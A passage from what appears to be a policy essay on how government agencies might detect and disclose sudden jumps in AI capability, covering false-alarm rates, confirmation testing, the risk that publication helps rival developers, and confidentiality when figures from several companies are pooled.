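False alarms are another reason to separate notice from response. Suppose an agency reviews 100 results a year and five are real jumps. It flags four of those, but also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 95, or about five. More than half of its alerts are then false. If a second, independent test has the same error rate, it will confirm only about one false alert every four years. Officials could therefore prepare after one result and wait for confirmation before taking costly steps, unless the possible harm was so great that waiting would be too risky. Barnett warns that nobody knows where the points of no return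 are, which supports acting early in such cases.

### Whether publication helps rivals

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure has drawbacks. Figures on computing power could reveal a new training run long before release, and a visible shift towards internal research could push competitors to follow. Rivals also learn from a published jump in capability that the advance is possible, and may spend more on pursuing it.

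They reply that companies can give sensitive details to regulators or auditors first and publish a summary after a short delay. Developers already publish many benchmark scores when they release a model, and Anthropic disclosed a large advance in Mythos's cyber abilities before any public release. So an official summary of a model close to release would add little to what rivals were about to learn. The risk of informing rivals is greater for a model the company intends to keep secret.

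Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments could combine several companies' figures. This protects confidentiality less when few companies report. If only two report, each can subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. With five, individual figures are harder to work out, but a jump at one company may also go unnoticed among ordinary results at the other four.

If the agency keeps secret which models it tested, outsiders cannot check its coverage figure. The agency could immediately publish the field and approximate size of a jump without naming the developer, then release the full entry on a fixed date. Until then, an independent auditor with access to the complete catalogue could confirm that the agency had counted the models it missed.
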